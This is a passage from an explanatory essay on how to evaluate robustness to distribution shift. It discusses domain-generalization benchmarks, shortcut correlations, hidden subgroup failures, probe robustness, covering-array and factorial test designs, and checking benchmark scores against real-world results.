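| SagNet | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| VREx | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.9 | −0.6 | +26.4 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| GroupDRO | −1.1 | −0.1 | −5.8 | +0.5 | +2.6 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| IRM | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +30.3 | −1.8 | +1.2 |

The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the count suggests. Ye and colleagues gave a method one point for each dataset where it beat ordinary training by more than ordinary training's standard error, and subtracted one for each clear loss, regardless of the size of the difference. By this score, MMD does well under diversity shift and badly under correlation shift. By average accuracy, it does the reverse, because it lost 4.3 points on Terra Incognita and gained 20.8 on Colored MNIST. SagNet's place among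 the winners depends on a tenth of a point on PACS. Ye and colleagues say that noise makes it unclear whether the results for each kind of shift form a compelling pattern.

The large gains on Colored MNIST did not carry over even to other datasets with correlation shift. In Ye and colleagues' results, IRM beat ordinary training by 30 points on Colored MNIST but trailed it by 1.8 on CelebA, and its 1.2-point lead on NICO is within the noise. Judging methods by Colored MNIST alone would have greatly overstated the progress. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a possible reason. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds the shortcut is simple and changes a great deal, which favours specialised methods, while the changes in datasets like those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are subtler and involve many features at once. IRM's loss on CelebA doesn't fit this account well.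 The benefit can also depend on the amount of data. In the 2026 paper's experiment on coloured digits, IRM's lead over ordinary training shrank from 3 points with 500 training images to 1 with 2,000.

### Realistic benchmarks that lack the harmful shift

The strongest objection to using natural test sets instead of artificial ones comes from Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks, including realistic ones, don't contain the shifts that would make a model's shortcuts fail. Models trained in the ordinary way do well on these benchmarks because their shortcuts still work.

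Their warning sign is "accuracy on the line", the pattern behind Taori and colleagues' baseline, in which accuracy under shift rises steadily with ordinary accuracy. If a benchmark penalized shortcuts, relying on them would raise some models' ordinary accuracy but lower their accuracy under shift, so the two would no longer rise together.

Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the paper, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosing the condition, so a model that relies on it will miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. A test set from another hospital won't reveal this if its patients also have tubes.

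An invented calculation shows when it would. Let the true label $y$ be +1 for a collapsed lung and −1 otherwise. The model sees two cues, the lung and the tube, each equal to $y$ plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. It adds the lung cue to $w$ times the tube cue and answers according to the sign of the total. At the new hospital, the tube cue has strength $m$ instead of 1. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are

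$$\text{ordinary} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right), \qquad \text{new hospital} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+mw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

A model that ignores the tube ($w = 0$) scores 84% at both hospitals. One that uses the cues equally ($w = 1$) scores 92% at the old hospital. At the new one, its score depends on $m$:

| Strength of the tube cue at the new hospital | Uses lung and tube | Uses lung only |
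|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (weaker) | 87% | 84% |
| 0.2 (much weaker) | 80% | 84% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50% | 84% |

In the first row, the shift lowers the score of the model that relies on the tube by five points, but that model still does better, so a benchmark like this would rank the shortcut model higher. The lung-only model is better only when $m$ is below about 0.41. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group, gives a matching condition that the misleading correlation must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

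The formula also shows why the line disappears. Ordinary accuracy rises as $w$ goes from 0 to 1, but accuracy at the new hospital rises only until $w = m$ and then falls. If the cue is reversed, accuracy there falls from the start. So when models differ mainly in how much they rely on the tube, a harmful shift makes the model with higher ordinary accuracy less accurate at the new hospital than the other.

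Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's collection and from *WILDS*. They found that most still showed accuracy on the line, and they list only a few as well specified. For future benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

### What the line can and cannot show

Whether a line is evidence of a bad benchmark depends on which models are compared. Suppose every model uses the tube cue with $w = 1$, but some read the lung better. Doubling the strength of the lung cue from 1 to 2 raises ordinary accuracy from 92% to 98%, and raises accuracy at the new hospital, where the tube cue is reversed, from 50% to 76%. The points lie on a rising line even though the shift is severe. A model that read the lung as well as the stronger model but ignored the tube would score 98% at the new hospital. The formal definition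 avoids this problem by requiring every possible model to lie near the line, but an audit can include only models that someone has trained.

Researchers who looked at more varied models have found exceptions. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases on Camelyon17 and four of five other datasets where models with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy under shift. Wenzel and colleagues had found no such cases in their much larger study.

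A benchmark isn't necessarily good if accuracy on it fails to rise with accuracy on the ordinary test, either. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models trained on coloured digits showed the usual rising line between the two accuracies when few training labels were wrong, but a falling one when many were. The lack of a rising line could therefore come from mislabelled training data or from a well-chosen test.

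*NICO++* (2023) argues that a benchmark evaluates generalisation best when the appearance of the data changes a lot and the relation between appearance and label changes little. This is close to the opposite of what Salaudeen and colleagues want, since a reversed shortcut is a change in that relation. Both positions are defensible, because one concerns coping with unfamiliar scenery and the other concerns resisting a misleading cue. This difference may partly explain why the best method on Waterbirds did so badly on NICO++.

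### Failures hidden in the average

A realistic test set may also contain a harmful shift that affects too few images to show up in the average. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models on each of several datasets and recorded which test images each model got right. They then used a program to search for the largest groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. To guard against flukes, they checked each group on models that hadn't been used to choose it.

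For each shifted test set, the table gives the largest group on which accuracy had a correlation of about −0.3 or lower with ordinary accuracy.

| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest such group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
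| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the complete sets, the correlation was 0.86 for the X-rays, 0.89 for the wildlife and 0.81 for the sketches. It stayed positive on random groups of images but was near zero on the images that most models got wrong.

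It is less certain that shortcuts are the cause. Mislabeled test images can also produce a negative correlation, because a better model will more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. The check on the most-missed images doesn't rule this out, since nearly all models fail on those, which leaves little variation to correlate. The medical records offer some support for shortcuts. The chosen X-rays differed from the full set in how often they showed support devices, a category that includes tubes, and in the patients' sex and race. But the reported differences are modest. For example, 68% of the chosen images had a label for other pleural conditions, compared with 61% of the full set.

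The pattern also didn't appear in vision-language models used without further training, whose correlations on the chosen groups ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof of robustness, because the ordinary test images may be as unfamiliar to these models as the shifted ones, or the models may have been trained on both.

One reply, which the paper associates with Wenzel and colleagues, is that a correlation isn't spurious if it improves accuracy over the whole test set. That is a fair answer for a group that only wants the most accurate overall count of animals, but a poor one for a hospital, because a model with higher average accuracy can still miss some patients' conditions more often.

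At the new camera location in Terra Incognita, the selection program left out pictures such as bobcats in daylight in the centre of the frame and chose ones such as partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. Across models, accuracy on one group of 1,000 photographs had a correlation of −0.77 with ordinary accuracy. All the photographs were real, and light, scenery and camera position had changed at once, as critics of synthetic tests recommend. Yet a conservation group that ranked models by their average score on the whole set would tend to choose those that did worse on these 1,000 pictures. To be valid, a benchmark made from natural data must also include the shift that matters to the user, with enough examples or a separate score, so that a model that fails under that shift ranks lower.

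## What a broader evaluation would need to measure

Narrow robustness tests are also common outside image recognition. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, for example to predict whether the model's answer is reliable. Papers report conflicting results on whether probes keep working on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) compares how 16 papers published since 2024 tested their probes, then reports much wider tests of its own.

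Three of the papers ran no tests under shift. Stacey and colleagues sorted the tests in the other 13 by what the probe had trained on: several datasets other than the test dataset, a single other dataset for the same task, or only datasets for different tasks. None of the 13 papers tested all three shifts. Stacey and colleagues report that 54% tested just one, but their table lists six papers (46%) with one shift and seven with two, so they may have swapped the percentages.

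The table gives little support to their suggestion that positive claims often rest on synthetic data. Only two of the seven papers with positive claims relied entirely on generated data, compared with one of the other six. Weak comparisons look like the bigger problem. A new probe should beat both a simple probe on the model's middle layers and the probability the model assigns to its own answer, which needs no training. None of the seven papers compared its method with both.

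For their own tests, Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes. The table shows some results for the model Llama-3.1-8B on short-answer questions. A score of 1 means the method ranks answers by reliability as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

| Method | No shift | Several other datasets | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, other tasks | One dataset, other task |
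|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Simple probe, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead (two-layer transformer) | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| HUQ-SATMD (probe plus answer probability) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Answer probability only | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

HUQ-SATMD did best in the second column, the only kind of shift its developers had tested, and worse than chance in the third. Under every other shift, the answer probability beat all the probes. On long answers, every method was close to chance under shift, although the simple probe did better when a language model judged which answers were correct.

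These tests took more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. They also can't show why a probe failed, because, as Stacey and colleagues acknowledge, changing the task usually also changes the subject, difficulty and answer length.

### Six things to measure

The evidence so far suggests that a broader evaluation should cover six things.

| What to measure | Procedure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced range of changes | Group changes by whether training on one protects against another, then test equal numbers from each group | Training a network for each change |
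| Changes in combination | Apply several changes to the same inputs used in the separate tests | The number of settings multiplies |
| Natural shifts | Keep whole cameras, hospitals or years out of the training data | Collecting and labelling data |
| Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy | Compare each model with the trend across many ordinary models | Testing dozens of models |
| The worst group and the spread | Report accuracy for each group and over repeated training runs | Group labels, and enough examples of rare groups |
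| Agreement with results in use | Score several models, run them all in real conditions and compare | Time, and labels for new data |

The easiest way to improve an existing set of corruptions is to balance it across categories. Laugros and colleagues predicted natural robustness somewhat better just by drawing six corruptions from more categories. Natural shifts need more care because, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue, a model's shortcuts may still work on a realistic test set.

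### Testing combinations without testing them all

Suppose the conservation group wants to test seven changes, each either present or absent: fog, dusk, blur, rain, a dirty lens, heavy image compression and a new background. Trying them one at a time takes eight tests, including one with unaltered photographs. Adding all 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs brings the total to 29. Testing every possible combination would take 2⁷ = 128 tests.

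For effects added by computer, 128 settings are manageable, since ImageNet-C already has 75 versions of each image. For robots, 128 is a lot, because it would take 256,000 trials at the 2,000 per setting that Fei and colleagues used for their pairs. The number of settings also grows quickly if the changes vary in strength. If each of the seven changes can be absent or present at one of five severities, there are 6⁷ = 279,936 settings.

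One way to cut the number is a pairwise covering array, a set of tests in which every two changes occur together, separately and not at all. Each pair has four such settings, which makes 84 in total. A single test covers 21 of them, one for each pair, so at least four tests are necessary. In practice, the minimum for seven changes is six, according to Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*. The group could use these:

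1. no changes
2. fog, dusk, blur and rain
3. fog, dirty lens, compression and new background
4. dusk, blur, dirty lens and compression
5. dusk, rain, dirty lens and new background
6. fog, blur, rain, compression and new background

This works because each change appears in a different set of three of the last five tests. Any two such sets overlap, so some test has both changes. The sets also differ, so each change appears in some test without the other. The first test has neither. Six tests are enough for up to ten changes. Covering every combination of three of the seven changes takes 12 tests, and every combination of four takes 24.

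Covering arrays are popular in software testing. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that it has never seen a failure that needed more than six. This pattern may not hold for learned models. In a tutorial, NIST (2019) explains that interactions in software affect which path a program takes, whereas a neural network can spread its reliance over many cues. Alavi's networks with eight redundant shortcuts sometimes showed no effect when one shortcut changed, and changing two might not be enough either.

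A covering array also does little to identify causes. If the model does badly in the sixth test, the cause could be any of its five changes, any of their ten pairs, or some larger combination.

A fractional factorial design, which is a balanced selection from the 128 settings, is better for measuring effects. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* gives one with eight tests for seven factors. Each change is present in four tests and absent in four, and its estimated effect is the difference between the average results of the two groups. Testing one change at a time also takes eight tests, but each estimate uses only two of them. If the changes don't interact and all the tests are equally noisy, the fractional design halves the standard error.

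If the changes do interact, the estimates can be badly wrong. In a design this small, the lens might be dirty in the tests with both fog and dusk or with neither, and clean in the rest. Suppose accuracy is 95% with neither, 80% in fog alone, 70% at dusk alone and 43% in fog at dusk, and that nothing else matters. Average accuracy is then (95 + 43) / 2 = 69% with a dirty lens and (80 + 70) / 2 = 75% with a clean one. The group would conclude that a dirty lens lowers accuracy by six points, when it has no effect and the difference comes from the interaction between fog and dusk.

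More tests reduce this confusion. Minitab's *Available 2 level factorial designs* lists a 16-test design for seven factors that separates the effect of each change from the interactions between pairs, though it still mixes the pair interactions with one another. Rocke's (2025) university lecture *Fractional Factorial Designs* gives a smaller example with four factors in eight tests, where the interaction between the first two factors cannot be distinguished from the interaction between the last two. With 64 of the 128 settings, the group could estimate all 21 pair interactions separately if interactions among five or more changes are negligible.

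None of this is possible with the cumulative levels of LIBERO-X, where each change arrives on top of all the earlier ones.

### Natural shifts in ten applications

*WILDS* is the best-known attempt to assemble natural shifts from many fields. Its ten datasets contain wildlife photographs, tumour slides, images of cells, molecules, wheat fields, online comments, two sets of satellite images, product reviews and computer code. Koh and colleagues chose them with specialists in each field. They required each dataset to reflect a realistic situation, show a drop in performance, and include training data from several sources, so that a method had some chance of learning what stays the same across sources.

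Some of the datasets test a model on sources missing from its training data, such as a new hospital. Others test it on groups that were in the training data but often rare, and score it on the group it handles worst. On the online comments, sorted by demographic group, an ordinary model identified toxic comments with 92.2% accuracy on average but only 56.0% in the worst group. Group DRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

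Worst-group scores are noisy, however. Over repeated training runs, the standard deviation was 3.6 points for the worst group and 0.1 for the average score, so a lead of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

*WILDS* also shows how to separate the effect of a shift from the effect of a harder test. In one dataset, models must find heads of wheat in photographs, and the training and test images come from different parts of the world. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so a model could score lower there even if it had trained on photographs from those regions. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included photographs from the test regions. On the same test photographs, this model scored 63.3% and the one trained without them scored 49.6%, a gap that harder pictures can't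 explain.

However, this comparison uses up labelled photographs from the new region, which are usually scarce. For most of the datasets, Koh and colleagues couldn't have trained a model entirely on data from the test sources, because most of the data came from the training sources.

### Choosing the shift in real data

A benchmark can test for a particular shift by dividing up existing data, without altering it. *ControlledShifts* tests models that predict how vehicles will move. It divides about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo in three ways. The first division holds back the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, the second holds back the 15% with the highest safety risk, and the third holds back unusual road layouts. The researchers also delete the irrelevant road users from the first test set, so that test is partly synthetic.

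The benchmark has two scores. Both compare a model's error $E$ with a reference error, on familiar scenes and on held-out ones:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{familiar}}}{E^{\text{model}}_{\text{familiar}}} \times \frac{E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{held-out}}}{E^{\text{model}}_{\text{held-out}}}}$$

For *quality*, the reference is a naive model that sees only the vehicle's own past movement. For *stability*, it is the same model trained and tested on a random division of the scenes. Higher is better for both, and each score is an average over five measures of error. Averaged over the three shifts, the results are:

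| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |

The naive model is the most stable and by far the least accurate. When the road layout changed, AutoBot's error in predicting a vehicle's final position rose by 37%, to 3.5 metres, while the naive model's fell by 5%, to 7.7 metres. Ranking the two by change in error would put the naive model first, even though its error is more than twice AutoBot's.

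The naive model's improvement also suggests that the held-out roads, many of which were long and straight, were easier. So dividing up real data doesn't remove the problem Koh and colleagues found with wheat. Because each model trained only once on each division, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

*ControlledShifts* applies its three shifts separately, but its data could also be used to test two shifts together. The held-out layouts and the held-out scenes with many irrelevant road users overlap by 9%, or roughly 1,100 scenes. Researchers could train a model without either group and test it on those scenes. The scenes with many irrelevant road users and the high-risk scenes overlap by only 1%, or about 130 scenes. Natural data often limit joint tests in this way, because rare conditions seldom occur together.

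### When the average describes nobody

A single overall score can be misleading even if the test set is broad. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose Harmony, a measure of whether a benchmark's overall score represents its parts, and apply it to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models.

The method first sorts the questions into groups on which the model gives similar patterns of answer probabilities. If group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$, the group's weight is

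$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall accuracy and $b$ is a scale based on how much the groups vary. The weights add up to 1. With $k$ groups, Harmony is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i,$$

which is 1 when the weights are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all of the weight.

Suppose 90% of the conservation group's test photographs show clear days, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 10% show fog at dusk, where it is right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is 85%, and Harmony is about 0.17, a clear warning. But if each condition makes up half the photographs, overall accuracy is 65%, which describes neither condition, yet Harmony is a perfect 1 because both groups are equally far from that average. Harmony therefore cannot replace reporting each group's accuracy, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues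 also recommend looking at.

In experiments that removed near-duplicate questions to make the benchmarks more balanced, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed about the same, while scores on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, often changed significantly. A model's PubMedQA score therefore depends partly on how many questions of each type the benchmark contains. Likewise, when a robustness benchmark averages scores over fifteen corruptions, four of which are blurs, the result depends partly on that mix.

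### Checking scores against results in use

Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that a high Harmony score doesn't rule out a mismatch with the real world. A good score on *WILDS* or *ControlledShifts* doesn't rule one out either. The direct check is to record several models' benchmark scores, run all the models on the same new cameras for a season, and see whether the scores predicted how the models ranked and the gaps between them.

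This check needn't take much labelling. To compare two models, people only have to label the photographs on which the models disagree, because the rest add equally to both scores. If the models disagree on a tenth of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, 100 labels are enough to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about two points. The photographs should come from many cameras, because a hundred pictures of the same clearing provide little more information than one. The check also needs more than two models, including some that scored poorly on the benchmark, or there will be too little variation to show whether benchmark scores predict accuracy on the photographs.

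### Objections to broader tests

*Natural data are expensive, and the right data may not exist.* The *WILDS* team had trouble finding natural speech from a wide enough range of people to test speech recognition across demographic groups, according to the slides of their talk. Medical records from different hospitals and years were available, but both the patients and the definitions of the labels had changed. A model could score lower on such data just because doctors had started using a diagnosis differently. For some applications, a synthetic test may be the only practical one.

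*Natural data don't show what caused a low score.* European and North American wheat fields differ in plant variety, light and growing conditions, and any or several of these differences could explain a low score in one region. Good records let researchers compare photographs that differ in fewer ways, but researchers can only match photographs on factors that someone recorded.

*Natural tests become outdated.* The *WILDS* results above come from 2021 models, so we can infer little from them about current ones. ImageNet-R has since become a much weaker test of unfamiliar images because models are now trained on web data, and the same can happen to any public dataset. The conservation group can avoid this by holding back photographs from new cameras each year. It would also have to run last year's model on the new photographs to check whether a higher score came from a better model or from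 easier photographs.

*No test set covers every use.* *ControlledShifts* says that its three shifts do not cover everything a vehicle may encounter. It leaves out weather and time of day because driving records of this kind generally lack them. Testing more of the anticipated conditions, or using natural data that includes some unanticipated ones, still does not show that a model is robust in general, so a benchmark score should come with a description of the conditions it covers.

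### Using single and joint tests together

Single-factor tests should come first because they are easy to run and interpret. The conservation group can test every candidate model in its eight settings and drop any that fails badly in a common condition. A model that gets 30% right at dusk is unlikely to do better in fog at dusk.

The separate results also give a prediction for each joint test. Suppose a model scores 95% on unaltered photographs, 80% in fog, 70% at dusk, 90% with blur and 85% in rain. For the second test in the covering array, which has all four changes, the multiplication rule predicts

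$$95 \times \frac{80}{95} \times \frac{70}{95} \times \frac{90}{95} \times \frac{85}{95} \approx 50\%.$$

If the measured accuracy is 48%, the group could have learned most of what it needs to know about that combination from the separate tests. If it is 30%, the changes do more harm together than the separate tests predicted, and the group can test the six pairs among those four changes to look for the cause. The eight separate settings, the five new ones in the covering array and these six pairs come to 19, compared with 128 for the full set. Even if a result is close to the prediction, some changes may still interact, because one pair may do less harm than expected and offset another that does more.

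The group should then choose between the remaining models by testing them on photographs from a valley kept out of training. If the model that did best on the synthetic tests is beaten there, the group should look at the photographs it got wrong, work out what they have in common and add that to the list of changes for the next round of single-factor tests.
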